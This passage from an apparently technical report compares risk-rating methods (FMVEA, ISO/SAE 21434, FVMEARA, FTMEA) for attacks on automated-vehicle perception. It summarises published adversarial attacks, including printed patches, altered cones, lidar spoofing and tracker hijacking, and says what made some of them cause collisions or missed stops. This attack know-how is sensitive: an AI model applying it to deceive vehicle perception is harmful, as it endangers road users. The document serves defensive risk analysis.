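Consider the printed patch that hides the stopped vehicle from the camera detector. The hacker in the engine test stand analysis had a motivation of 1 and capabilities of 2, and the same person will do here. If the detector uses commercially available parts and software, its unusualness is 2. That leaves reachability, which analysts could read in two ways:

| Reading of reachability | Reachability | Unusualness | Motivation | Capabilities | Attack probability |
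|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access through a network | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Access from a public place | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

An analyst who follows the wording enters 1, because a patch needs no network connection. That score is hard to defend. On the test stand, the same hacker scored 7 for getting into the plant and tapping an internal cable, which is surely harder than sticking a patch on a parked van.

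The scale underrates attacks through the scene because it treats the absence of a network connection as protection. Schmittner and colleagues considered an attack relatively improbable if the system had no connection to a public network and was also in a restricted area, but the scale includes only the network condition. This omission matters little in a factory, where the building keeps strangers away from the equipment, but a car's camera operates on public roads, where strangers can alter the scene.

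A team can fix this by defining reachability as how easily somebody can get a signal to the component. The score would be 3 if anyone can do so from a public place, 2 if they need access to a private site such as a workshop, and 1 if they have to open the car. Foreign lidar pulses would then also score 3. The team has to apply the new definition to every row, or the totals will not be comparable.

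The patch's score of 8 also depends on who the attacker is. Someone who wants to injure a particular passenger has a motivation score of 3, which raises the total to 10. The test stand table scored an insider and a hacker separately, and the patch row also needs a separate score for each type of attacker.

A more basic weakness is that two factors describe the attacker and two describe the system, but none describes the attack itself. Printing a patch is much easier than keeping a laser pointed at the lidar of a moving car, yet both attacks score 8 when the hacker is the same and the components are similar.

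### Multiplying severity by attack probability

Schmittner and colleagues rate severity with one of four words, from insignificant to catastrophic, and list it beside each attack probability without combining the two. Chockalingam and colleagues divide the method into eight steps, the last of which is to multiply severity by attack probability. A team first has to turn the severity words into numbers. If "catastrophic" is 4, the patch gets a risk number of 24 or 32, depending on how the team interprets reachability.

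Multiplication assumes that the numbers measure amounts, so that 4 is twice as bad as 2. Both scales only put things in order. Nothing in the method makes a catastrophic effect exactly four times as bad as an insignificant one, or an attack that scores 12 three times as likely as one that scores 4. The starting points are arbitrary too, and this can change the ranking. Suppose a team subtracts 3 from every attack score so that the scale begins at 1:

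| Row | Severity | Attack score | Product | Attack score minus 3 | New product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 18 | 6 | 12 |

Row A ranks first on the original scale and row B ranks first on the shifted scale, although the team has learned nothing new about either attack.

Multiplying the ratings also compresses large differences. For the same severity, the risk number of the most likely attack is only three times that of the least likely, whereas failure rates of real components can differ by factors of thousands. FMEA's risk priority number has the same faults, as the example of the deadly failure and the frequent nuisance with equal scores showed. FMVEA makes them worse by putting two kinds of likelihood in one table.

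It seems better to keep severity and attack probability in separate columns and sort by severity first. A matrix that assigns a priority to each pair of ratings also works. Its priorities are still a matter of judgement, but people can see and dispute them more easily than priorities calculated by multiplying the two ratings.

### Failure rates and attackers who choose their moment

An analyst cannot tell from a matrix or a product of ratings whether a cracked solder joint is more likely than an adversarial patch. Schmittner and colleagues acknowledge that their scale is not calibrated against failure probability, as it would need to be in a common method for safety and security. They also say that it is based on assumptions rather than data about how often attacks happen.

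Schmittner and colleagues hoped that honeypots, decoy systems that record attempts to break in, would eventually supply data on the likelihood of attack. The security company Trend Micro set up three imitations of industrial equipment and counted 39 attacks in 28 days, excluding automated ones. Schmittner and colleagues advise treating such figures as a rough guide to the size of the threat. The figures are even less useful for an adversarial patch, because attackers can find a decoy server by searching the internet, whereas a car encounters a patch only if it drives past one.

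The main difficulty is that an attacker chooses when to act, and more data would not remove it. Suppose the camera goes blank for a moment once every 1,000 hours, and the car depends on it to brake for a stopped vehicle during 4 seconds in every 10 hours of driving. Those seconds are 1/9,000 of the driving time. If the two events are independent, they coincide about once in nine million hours. Most random faults are harmless because they happen when little depends on the component.

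The patch is on the stopped vehicle, so it is in view exactly when the car has to brake, and the factor of 1/9,000 does not apply. A low rate of attacks can therefore be more dangerous than a much higher rate of faults, and a team that compares the two rates directly will underestimate the risk from attacks.

Attacks also spread differently from faults. A cracked joint in one car is little evidence of cracked joints in others, but a pattern that works against one car may work against every car with the same network. Attackers also respond to countermeasures. If the carmaker makes the camera detector more robust, attackers may target the lidar more often, even though it will break down no more often than before. Schmittner and colleagues add that attack methods and knowledge of the systems change over time, so security measures have a shorter life than safety measures. An attack rating therefore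 needs a date, and a new review whenever somebody publishes a relevant attack.

Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security*, nevertheless put failures and attacks into one probability model. They describe hardware failures with a Weibull distribution, a common curve for how the chance of failure changes with age. For attacks they assume that the number of attempts per unit of time grows as a power of time:

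λ(*t*) = α*t*^β

If α is 0.01 and β is 1, with time in days, the expected number of attempts is 0.5 in the first 10 days and 50 in the first 100. Li and colleagues then use a copula, a function that combines the probabilities of two events into the probability that both occur, given how strongly the events depend on each other. Suppose the chance of a hardware failure within a year is 1 per cent and the chance of a successful attack is 2 per cent. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.02 per cent. If they depend on each other as strongly as possible, it is 1 per cent, fifty times higher.

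This is a useful warning against multiplying probabilities as if attacks and failures were independent. It doesn't solve the calibration problem, because someone still has to supply α, β and the strength of the dependence, which Li and colleagues explore in simulations. The power law describes an attacker who injects false data at an increasing rate, but it fits a patch poorly, because the attacker acts once and the patch then affects every susceptible car that passes.

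### Attack feasibility in ISO/SAE 21434

Under the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, analysts rate an attack's feasibility as high, medium, low or very low based on the effort it would take, without considering how often attacks occur. If an attacker has several ways of reaching the same result, the easiest one determines the rating. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) explains how analysts combine feasibility with a rating of the impact to obtain a risk value from 1 to 5.

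This describes the attack itself, which FMVEA's scale does not. However, the standard lets the analyst choose the method, and its three example methods give very different ratings for a patch.

The simplest example looks only at the attacker's route to the target. A network attack is rated high, one from an adjacent network medium, local access low and physical access very low. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, point out that every attack requiring physical access is therefore rated very low, however easy it is. The second example comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scheme for rating software weaknesses, and multiplies four values:

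*E* = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*

*V* stands for the attack route, *C* for the complexity of the attack, *P* for the privileges the attacker needs and *U* for whether a user has to do something. For a physical route, *V* is 0.20, so *E* is at most 0.91 even when the other three values favour the attacker as much as possible. Any *E* up to 1.05 is rated very low.

Breier and Hou write about attacks on chips, such as reading out secret keys through a debugging port, but their criticism also applies to the patch. If an analyst classes the patch as a physical attack, both methods rate it very low. With the standard's example matrix, even an attack that could kill someone then has a risk value of only 2 out of 5. FMVEA's reachability factor has the same error, since both schemes assume that an attacker without a network connection will struggle to get near the target.

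The classification also affects how thoroughly the result is checked. The standard has four cybersecurity assurance levels, which set how rigorous the security work should be. Its example derives the level from the impact and the attack route. Breier and Hou note that a physical attack with severe impact gets level 2, the lowest level for that impact.

#### Adding up the effort

The third example, the attack-potential method, is much better suited to perception. It adds points for five kinds of effort, and a high total means a difficult attack:

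| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, made to order 7, several kinds made to order 9 |

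Attack feasibility is rated high for a total of up to 13, medium for 14 to 19, low for 20 to 24, and very low for 25 or more. In an example from *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026), the attacker records a vehicle's data traffic and then falsifies one channel. The attack takes up to a week (1) and requires a proficient attacker (3), public knowledge (0), a moderate window of opportunity (4) and a laptop (0). The total is 8, so the feasibility is high.

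For the patch, the result depends on how much of the work somebody else has already done. The window is easy, because sticking a patch on a parked vehicle takes minutes, and a printer is standard equipment. With illustrative levels for the other factors, the same patch can get any of the four ratings:

| Attacker's situation | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Feasibility |
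|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prints a published pattern that works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High |
| Needs a month and confidential details of the network | 4 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 18 | Medium |
| Needs six months but only public knowledge | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 | Low |
| Needs six months and confidential details | 17 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 31 | Very low |

Breier and Hou found the same spread when they rated four attacks on unprotected chips. The ratings of three attacks varied with the attacker's circumstances, and one of these, which disturbs a chip with electromagnetic pulses, received all four possible ratings. Much of this variation depends on whether the attack has been published, because the first attacker may need months of experiments, while later attackers only have to repeat the published steps.

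The jump from 4 points for a month to 17 for six months makes the rating particularly sensitive to the time estimate. EVITA, an earlier European project on vehicle security, gave 10 points for up to six months, according to Abouelnaga and Jakobs. With that value, the patch in the third row would total 17 and be rated medium instead of low. Neither value is more correct, so a table should name the version of the scale it uses.

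Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*, surveyed 42 security papers and treated printed images, stickers and 3D-printed objects as a separate class. They rated published camera attacks under ISO/SAE 21434 but left elapsed time out of the sum. This avoids an estimate that published experiments rarely support. However, it would lower the score of the patch in the third row to 7 points, giving it a high rating unless the thresholds also changed.

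#### Designing a patch and using it

Breier and Hou describe a good remedy from smart card certification, where evaluators rate the effort of creating an attack separately from the effort of repeating it on another card. ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't make this distinction, but an FMVEA team can. For the patch, the team would enter one rating for designing the pattern and another for printing and attaching it, and only the second would matter once a working pattern is public.

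The distinction also shows the limits of a common rule for attacks with several steps. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) gives such an attack the feasibility of its hardest step. Before the patch design is published, designing the patch is the hardest step, so the rating may be low. Once the design is published, the attacker can skip that step, so the rating should change to high the same day, even though the car has not changed.

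Even with separate ratings for severity and likelihood, a single number may not be enough to rate the likelihood of attack. Breier and Hou cite earlier work on machine-learning models for automated driving, in which Schröder and Breier concluded that one value cannot express an attacker's effort. Breier and Hou also report complaints from industry that attack-potential ratings are inconsistent, partly because analysts interpret the window of opportunity very differently. For a patch, one analyst might consider the minutes it takes to attach it, and another the seconds it is in the car's view.

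Pavlitska and colleagues rated a very similar attack, a sticker that makes the road appear empty to the network, without adding up points. They gave it medium feasibility because the attacker needs physical proximity, and high risk because the car may crash. They rated poisoning the training data as more feasible, calling it an "easy injection". This ranking is questionable because anyone can walk up to a parked van, while a carmaker's training data are usually harder to reach unless the company collects them from public sources.

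### FVMEARA

In 2020, Riad Chemali and two colleagues presented FVMEARA (failure and vulnerability modes and effects analysis and risk assessment), a successor to FMVEA for industrial control systems. Chemali describes the method in 23 steps, under a French name, in his 2021 University of Lille thesis, *Méthodologie orientée sûreté de fonctionnement pour la cybersécurité des systèmes de contrôle-commande*. He argues that the likelihood of an attack is impractical to estimate and sometimes meaningless, so he replaces it with a score for how easily someone can exploit the vulnerability.

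Chemali assumes that all attackers are similarly motivated and want to cause as much damage as possible. This assumption removes the most speculative factor in FMVEA's scale. It also fits an attacker who wants a car to crash, though it overstates the danger from pranksters and researchers.

The vulnerability score runs from 0 to 10. It is the product of six values and a constant:

Score = 20 × access route × complexity × authentication × exploit maturity × available fixes × confidence in the report

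The last three account for how the situation changes over time. For example, exploit maturity is 0.85 if nobody has shown that an attack works and 1.0 if a mature exploit exists. This scoring is more systematic than FMVEA's scale and would let a team update the patch row when somebody publishes a pattern.

The access route is hard to rate for a patch, which is a physical object but affects the camera through light, without touching the car. Chemali gives 1.0 to a wireless route, 0.395 to a wired one and 0.2 to one that needs a physical device, such as a USB stick. If the other values are at their highest, an access value of 1.0 gives a score of 10, which counts as very high, while 0.2 gives a score of 2, which counts as low.

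According to Chemali's history of CVSS, users found many scores in the first version too low. Statisticians traced this largely to the heavy use of multiplication, since one low value could reduce a score by three or four points. The second version replaced much of the multiplication with a weighted sum of impact and exploitability. FVMEARA moves impact to a separate severity rating and multiplies all the remaining factors, so one low value may again reduce the score too much.

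The severity rating, *G*, mixes in several things that FMEA keeps apart:

*G* = (safety impact + security impact + financial impact) × (1 − detection) × (1 − safety system coverage) × zone × share of targets

Suppose the patch leads to a fatal crash, with illustrative impacts of 10,000 for safety, 3,750 for security and 250 for finance. If nothing detects the attack, no safety system covers it, the zone factor is 1 and most cars are vulnerable, *G* is 14,000, which is above the catastrophic threshold of 10,000. If at most a quarter of the cars are vulnerable, the last factor is 0.25 and *G* falls to 3,500, which is only critical, even though the crash is just as fatal for the people in the car. For perception, it would be better to record the share of vulnerable cars in its own column and rate severity by what happens on the road.

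FVMEARA rates failures in a matrix of probability and severity, and attacks in a second matrix that uses the vulnerability score in place of probability. A later step aligns the two. This separation is sensible and more cautious than comparing failures and attacks by a single product, but a "high" in one matrix still has no measured relation to a "high" in the other.

Taken together, the methods give very different ratings for the same patch:

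| Method | Assumption | Rating of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| FMVEA | Reachability means network access | 6 out of 12 |
| FMVEA | Reachability means a public place | 8 out of 12 |
| ISO/SAE 21434, attack route | The patch is a physical attack | Very low |
| ISO/SAE 21434, attack potential | A working pattern is public | High |
| Pavlitska and colleagues | Attacker needs physical proximity | Medium |
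| FVMEARA | Access value 0.2 | 2 out of 10, low |
| FVMEARA | Access value 1.0 | 10 out of 10, very high |

Anyone comparing two teams' tables therefore needs to know the method and the assumption as well as the rating.

### FTMEA and its correction factors

FTMEA (failure and threat mode and effect analysis), the Bosch method, instead corrects FMEA ratings for the side effects of security measures on safety and of safety measures on security. Armato and colleagues leave severity unchanged. They multiply the occurrence and detection ratings by 1 minus the sum of the relevant factors, which range from −1 to 1, then round down and keep the results between 1 and 10.

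Suppose a failure has a severity of 9, an occurrence of 4 and a detection rating of 6, which gives a risk priority number of 216. If only detection changes, the factors have these effects:

| Sum of the factors | Before rounding and limits | Corrected detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 216 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 108 |
| 1.2 | −1.2 | 1 | 36 |
| −0.5 | 9 | 9 | 324 |
| 0.01 | 5.94 | 5 | 180 |
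| −0.1 | 6.6 | 6 | 216 |

Three measures with a factor of 0.4 each add up to 1.2, which brings the rating to its lower limit, meaning near-certain detection. If each measure caught 40 per cent of failures independently, together they would catch about 78 per cent (1 − 0.6³), and fewer if they tended to catch the same ones. Adding the factors therefore overstates what several partial measures achieve.

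Rounding down also biases the rating towards lower risk. A mitigating factor of only 0.01 lowers the rating by a full point and the RPN by 36, while a harmful factor of 0.1 changes neither. Rounding to the nearest whole number would remove most of this bias.

#### The register

In the sensor chip that Armato and colleagues analysed, a wrong calibration value could trigger the brakes or cause an inaccurate detection. The register that stores these values has a parity check, which detects some corrupted values, and a lock, which blocks changes made without a secret key. The lock is meant to stop attackers, but it also prevents the chip from accidentally overwriting the register. Armato and colleagues therefore treat accidental overwriting as fully covered. They treat faults in the write circuitry as partly covered, because the lock's alarm can reveal some of them. Both failures get better detection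 ratings and lower RPNs as a result.

This is a sound example of a security measure that helps safety, but it is rather one-sided as evidence for the method. The paper reports only reductions and describes the two original ratings as overestimated risks. It adds that such improvements let a team save effort and avoid further measures. The formula allows for harmful factors, but the case study doesn't include one. A lock could presumably also do harm, for instance by blocking a legitimate correction of the calibration when the key is missing.

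Armato and colleagues derive the factors from the circuit's netlist, a complete list of the chip's logic gates and the connections between them. They start from the output where the error appears, trace back through every gate that can influence it, and count how many of these gates an attacker can also control. For the lock, they calculate how much harder it makes setting the register from outside. Measuring the circuit is an advance on relying on expert judgement alone. However, others can't easily check the numbers because Armato and colleagues used their own unpublished scripts. The link between gate counts and actual failures also remains an assumption, since they left the comparison with dynamic simulations for later work.

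#### A netlist for a neural network

The chip that runs the camera detector also has a netlist, but it does not reflect the detector's vulnerability to the patch, because the network's learned settings are data in the chip's memory. Engineers could retrain the detector to withstand the patch and run it on the same chip without changing any gate or connection. A measure taken from the netlist would therefore give the vulnerable network and the retrained one the same factor.

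The network's connection diagram is a closer counterpart. An analyst can trace back from the score for "car" to all the pixels that influence it, much as Armato and colleagues trace back from the chip's output. But the diagram also stays the same when engineers retrain the network, and it shows which pixels can affect the score but not by how much.

Engineers can calculate how strongly the score reacts to a small change in each pixel. The result depends on the model's learned parameters, so it could show the effect of retraining. It also depends on the image, so engineers have to repeat the calculation for different vehicles, distances and lighting. The reaction to small changes may not predict the effect of a large patch.

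Tests are therefore the most credible source of factors for a detector. Suppose engineers train a detector with patched images, and it then withstands most patches but misses ordinary vehicles in 6 per cent of frames instead of 5. Ordinary misses are now 20 per cent more frequent, which the engineers could enter as a factor of −0.2 in the failure row. With an occurrence rating of 4, the formula gives 4.8, which rounds down to 4, so the table does not show the harm. An improvement of the same size would give 3.2 and lower the rating to 3. A team that uses the formula for a neural network should keep the decimals and remeasure the factors each time it retrains the network.

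## Tracing a component's error to the vehicle's behaviour

The severity rating in an FMVEA row depends on the vehicle-level effect. If an attack makes the camera detector miss a stopped vehicle, the analyst has to predict what the car will do after fusion, tracking and planning have processed the detector's output. Researchers measure component errors and vehicle behaviour separately. The component-level success rate is the share of frames or trials in which an attack makes the targeted component err. The vehicle-level violation rate is the share of driving runs in which the car collides or breaks a traffic rule. These rates can differ widely, so an analyst who looks only at the component may rate the severity too low or too high.

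### Sensors rated safe because of fusion

Bényei, Vida and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Highway-pilot Function Based on FMEA Safety Analysis*, analysed a function that drives a car on the motorway with a camera and radars. They used an ordinary FMEA table and entered "cyber-attack" as a cause where they thought one plausible. Some of their rows are:

| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Cyberattack listed as a cause? | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
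|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | False object classification | Collision | No | 6 | 2 | 2 | 24 |
| Radar | Misses an object | Collision | No | 9 | 2 | 2 | 36 |
| Stability control | False situation analysis | No braking when needed | Yes | 8 | 2 | 7 | 112 |
| Speed sensor | False speed signal | Wrong brake force | Yes | 5 | 3 | 5 | 75 |

Attacks on stability control rank highest because every request to brake or accelerate passes through it, and it takes its information from the car's internal network. Bényei and colleagues set aside attacks on the camera and radar because these sensors should be isolated from outside networks, and fusion should compensate if an attacker deceives only one of them.

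Isolation does not protect against a patch on the vehicle ahead, because the patch reaches the camera as light. The paper's summary warns that hiding an object from both sensors would be very dangerous, but it covers only attackers who overwrite messages between control units or gain access to the controllers, not those who alter what the camera sees.

The camera's low score also comes partly from the severity ratings. Each failure mode has a single severity, so a collision caused by the camera is rated 6, the same as a lane change the car cannot carry out, while a collision caused by the radar is rated 9. If the camera row also had a severity of 9, and its detection rating rose to 7 because a camera that films a patch reports no fault, the row would score 9 × 2 × 7 = 126, more than any of the attacks on stability control.

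Bényei and colleagues wanted to raise questions about possible failures rather than list every vulnerability. They finished the paper in early 2019, when trust in fusion was common. The main experiments challenging that trust appeared two years later.

### Attacks that fusion did not stop

Fusion protects against simple attacks. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) simulated false lidar points where the camera image showed nothing unusual. Against three of four fusion algorithms, the attack generally succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. The fourth was more vulnerable, but nearly 40 per cent of its detections were false even without an attack.

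The result changed when the false points were in line with a real vehicle, in front of or behind it. The camera's box doesn't show distance, so it appeared to confirm the false points. All eight algorithms in the study were vulnerable to this "frustum attack", including the five that combine camera and lidar, even though the attacker did not tamper with the camera.

The attack could create a false object near almost every vehicle between 15 and 40 metres away. At 35 metres, it could also make about half of the real vehicles disappear from the output of all but one of the algorithms in the large-scale test. These are best cases for the attacker, because Hallyburton and colleagues counted a vehicle as attackable if any of the combinations they tried worked. A single attempt on a passing car would succeed less often.

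They also tested the effect on driving with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo misidentified the false points as a nearby object, braked hard and stopped in the middle of the lane. They altered recorded sensor data, ran the software on it and replayed the resulting commands in a simulator, so this was not a full closed-loop test. In their physical experiments, the victim car and the attacking device were both stationary. The experiments make needless braking a credible vehicle-level effect but do not establish how often somebody could cause it in traffic.

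For the example car, these results mean that "camera" is too broad an entry in the safeguard column of a lidar row. The camera can confirm that a vehicle is ahead, but it is a poor check on the lidar's distance measurement.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, attacked the camera and lidar together by changing the shape of a traffic cone so that neither detector recognised it. In 100 simulated runs at 30 kilometres an hour, a car controlled by Apollo always hit the altered cone and always stopped for a normal one. The logs showed that both detectors had missed the altered cone in every frame, so there were no detections of it to fuse.

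The physical evidence is strong for the lidar alone and weaker for both sensors together. A lidar on a real car missed a full-size altered cube in 107 of 108 frames, but detected a normal cube in 84 of 99. Physical tests of both sensors together used only a miniature road, where the altered cone went undetected at 18 of 20 positions. The attack also assumed full knowledge of the perception software, and the fusion step followed fixed rules.

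Later work suggests that fusion inside a neural network doesn't solve the problem. Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested networks that combine sensor data into a bird's-eye view. They found that even the models with several sensors had "limited resilience". The paper also includes a simulated collision with a car that perception had failed to detect.

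None of these experiments used the highway pilot's camera and radar, so they do not directly refute its ratings. Cao and colleagues think adding radar might make their attack harder, but they also note that an object's shape affects radar reflections.

### Two sensors and one cause

The case for fusion as a safeguard rests on multiplying probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the camera detector misses a stopped vehicle in 1 approach out of 100, and so does the lidar detector. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same vehicle in 1 approach out of 10,000:

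0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The multiplication does not apply when both detectors fail from a common cause. If the stopped vehicle carries an object that deceives both detectors, the second sensor gives no protection.

Even a rare common cause can dominate the total. Suppose 1 stopped vehicle in 1,000 carries an object that always hides it from both detectors. The chance that both miss a vehicle is then:

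0.001 + (0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0011

The common cause accounts for about ten elevenths of this total, which is 11 times the figure for independent misses alone. Improving the camera detector to miss only 1 ordinary vehicle in 1,000 would therefore reduce the total only from about 0.0011 to 0.00101. A third sensor would reduce it much further if the object could not deceive that sensor too, but would otherwise make little difference.

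To find these cases, an FMVEA team has to check whether the cause in the camera row could also produce the error in the lidar row. An object with an unusual shape may produce both errors, but a printed patch usually can't, since ink changes the colour of a surface and not its shape.

### Stop signs that the detector missed and the car obeyed

An analyst can also overestimate an attack. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) examined published attacks that hide stop signs from camera detectors. They filmed printed signs from 45 metres down to 4 metres away and measured how often each detector found them. They then applied these detection rates to a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and brakes. The most successful attack had a component-level success rate of 71.2 per cent, but no attack made the car overrun the stop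 line at 25, 30 or 35 miles an hour (40 to 56 kilometres an hour).

The figure of 71.2 per cent is misleading because it averages over nine distance ranges. In the five farthest, beyond 20 metres, this detector never found the patched sign or the normal one. In the four nearer ranges, it missed the patched sign in 35 per cent of frames on average and the normal sign in 24 per cent. The patch therefore accounted for only a small part of the apparent success.

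The distances explain the result more clearly for YOLOv5, a better detector. The last column below is for a patch that the researchers redesigned to work at the distances where the car must decide whether to stop.

| Distance to the sign | Frames with a normal sign detected | With the original patch | With the redesigned patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–35 m | 52.3% | 3.9% | 0% |
| 25–30 m | 89.4% | 48.4% | 0.3% |
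| 20–25 m | 98.7% | 88.2% | 6.6% |
| 15–20 m | 100% | 99.7% | 52.8% |
| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% | 95.7% |

At 35 miles an hour, the car needs about 20 metres to stop. With the original patch, the detector usually detected the sign before that point, and the tracker then kept track of it. With the redesigned patch, the detector detected the sign too late, and the car overran the line in all ten runs. The violation rate at this speed rose from 0 to 100 per cent, although the component-level success rate rose only from 41.0 to 62.3 per cent.

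Speed made a large difference. The same redesigned attack caused violations in 80 per cent of runs at 30 miles an hour but in only 10 per cent at 25 miles an hour, even after a further adjustment. The redesigned attacks caused violations in about 70 per cent of runs across the detectors and speeds for which the car reliably stopped at a normal sign.

The original attacks' zero violation rate also depends on the car. When Wang and colleagues made the car brake gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared, one original patch caused violations in 20 per cent of runs with one tracker setting and 50 per cent with another. It caused none when the car braked hard, at 6.0 metres per second squared. Braking gently to a stop from 35 miles an hour takes about 36 metres, and the original patch hid the sign completely at that distance.

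An attack that hides pedestrians with a printed T-shirt was more dangerous even without the redesign. It led to collisions in about 47 per cent of simulated runs, and in all runs for one detector at 30 and 35 miles an hour. An analyst therefore can't assume that the stop-sign result applies to other objects.

If a car passes all ten runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The zero violation rates are good evidence that the original attacks were much weaker than their component-level rates suggested, but do not prove the attacks harmless.

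### How a tracker absorbs misses

Suppose a patch makes the camera detector miss the stopped vehicle in 60 per cent of frames, and the tracker deletes an object only after ten misses in a row. If each frame is independent of the others, the chance that the next ten frames are all misses is:

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

This is about 1 in 165. The next table gives the same calculation for other trackers and for stronger attacks. The settings for Autoware and Apollo, two open-source driving systems, come from the stop-sign study.

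| Misses before deletion | Setting | 60% missed | 90% missed | 98% missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Autoware | 8% | 59% | 90% |
| 6 | Apollo | 5% | 53% | 89% |
| 10 | Invented example | 0.6% | 35% | 82% |
| 40 | Research tracker | Almost 0 | 1.5% | 45% |
| 60 | Two seconds at 30 frames a second | Almost 0 | 0.2% | 30% |

These are the chances for one particular series of frames, but an approach contains many overlapping series. At 90 kilometres an hour, the example car covers 150 metres in 60 updates. The chance of at least one run of ten misses in those 60 updates is about 12 per cent, twenty times the chance for one particular series of ten. Most of these runs would do no harm because the detector would find the vehicle again while there was still room to brake.

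The assumption of independence is more serious. In the stop-sign study, Wang and colleagues dropped detections at random, using the rate they had measured for each distance band of about five metres. Their simulation preserved the effect of distance but not the order of hits and misses within each band. On a real road, misses probably come in groups, because a patch looks almost the same from one frame to the next, as does the dark car that Salay and colleagues describe.

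Suppose a detector misses a vehicle in 60 frames out of 100. If the misses are scattered at random, a tracker that deletes an object after ten consecutive misses will usually keep the vehicle. If they are the last 60 frames of the approach, the tracker will delete it. The detector's miss rate is 60 per cent in both cases, so an FMVEA team should also ask for the longest run of misses and the distance at which it occurred.

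Grouping probably made little difference to the results for the original patch on YOLOv5 when the car braked hard, because the detector found the sign in at least 88 per cent of frames in the ranges that mattered. Grouping could make much more difference where the detection rate was near 50 per cent.

### Brief errors that persist

The tracker keeps an object for a while after detections stop, which helps the car when detections are missed but can also prolong a false one. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) calculated that an attacker would need to cause about 60 consecutive misses to erase an object from a common type of tracker. They believed the attacks known at the time could not achieve this, because it requires a success rate above 98 per cent in each frame.

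They then shifted the object's box slightly to one side instead of removing it. The tracker treated the shift as movement and predicted that the object would continue in that direction. Altering two or three frames was enough on average. Altering three frames in a row succeeded in nearly 100 per cent of attempts, compared with at most 25 per cent for attacks that only removed the box.

The error continues after the detector recovers, because the tracker no longer matches the correct box to the object. The false track can last for 60 frames, or two seconds, and the tracker needs six detections, or 0.2 seconds, to start a new track for the real vehicle. At 90 kilometres an hour, the example car travels 50 metres in two seconds and 5 metres in 0.2 seconds.

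The two consequences therefore deserve different ratings. If the attacker makes a parked car seem to move into the lane, two seconds is easily long enough to cause needless hard braking. If the attacker makes the vehicle ahead seem to move out of the lane, the car loses track of it for only 0.2 seconds after the attack ends. Jia and colleagues consider a crash possible in this case, but the gap alone seems unlikely to cause one unless the car is already very close to the vehicle ahead. They tested the attack on 20 video clips, so they measured tracking errors, not collisions.

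A similar error can start with the lidar. In a simulated motorway scene, Hallyburton and colleagues moved false points gradually away from the car for one second. The tracker had a check for implausible jumps, but it still accepted the points and predicted that the vehicle ahead was accelerating away. Adaptive cruise control would then speed the car up towards a vehicle that had not changed its speed.

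More recent attacks use physical objects instead of altered video. *ControlLoc* (2024) uses a patch to redirect tracks and does not require the attacker to know the tracking algorithm. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) targets the identities that a tracker assigns to objects. *SlowTrack* (2023) describes an attack that slows camera perception. The boxes may be correct when they arrive, but the example car travels another 2.5 metres for each tenth of a second of delay.

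In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), several vehicles share their sensor data and one of them sends false data. Some simulated attacks ended in collisions at 12 to 14 kilometres an hour or in needless braking, while others failed at different stages:

| Stage | What stopped the attack |
|---|---|
| Detection | The attacker altered only every other frame, and the car detected the obstacle in an unaltered one |
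| Tracking | The tracker smoothed out a very small change in position almost completely |
| Planning | A false vehicle cut in too far ahead for the planner to react |

The size of the error did not reliably indicate the danger. One attack succeeded with an average error of 0.96 metres in the predicted path because the path led towards the car, while another failed with an error of 6.64 metres because the path led away from it. An FMVEA row for a wrong position should therefore give the direction of the error as well as its size.

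### Traffic signs in commercial cars

Commercial cars can have safeguards that researchers do not know about when they design an attack. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three published methods of hiding signs on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect in any of three trials. The other two worked in every trial, and both targeted the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6 per cent for attacks on unfamiliar detectors.

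Two of the six attacks on the one vulnerable car's stop-sign recognition worked every time, but the overall rate is so low that an analyst could rate the attack as unlikely. A carmaker needs the result for its own model, since the average across brands is of little use in its FMVEA.

Part of the difference may come from memory. Three of the four cars stored a sign after detecting it for a second and kept it until they had passed its location, even if it had been out of sight for a minute. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work whenever the car could recognise the sign, while an attack that makes the car report a false sign has to work only once.

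Suppose an approach contains five such moments and the attack works in 60 per cent of cases at each. If the moments are independent, the chances are:

Hiding a real sign: 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

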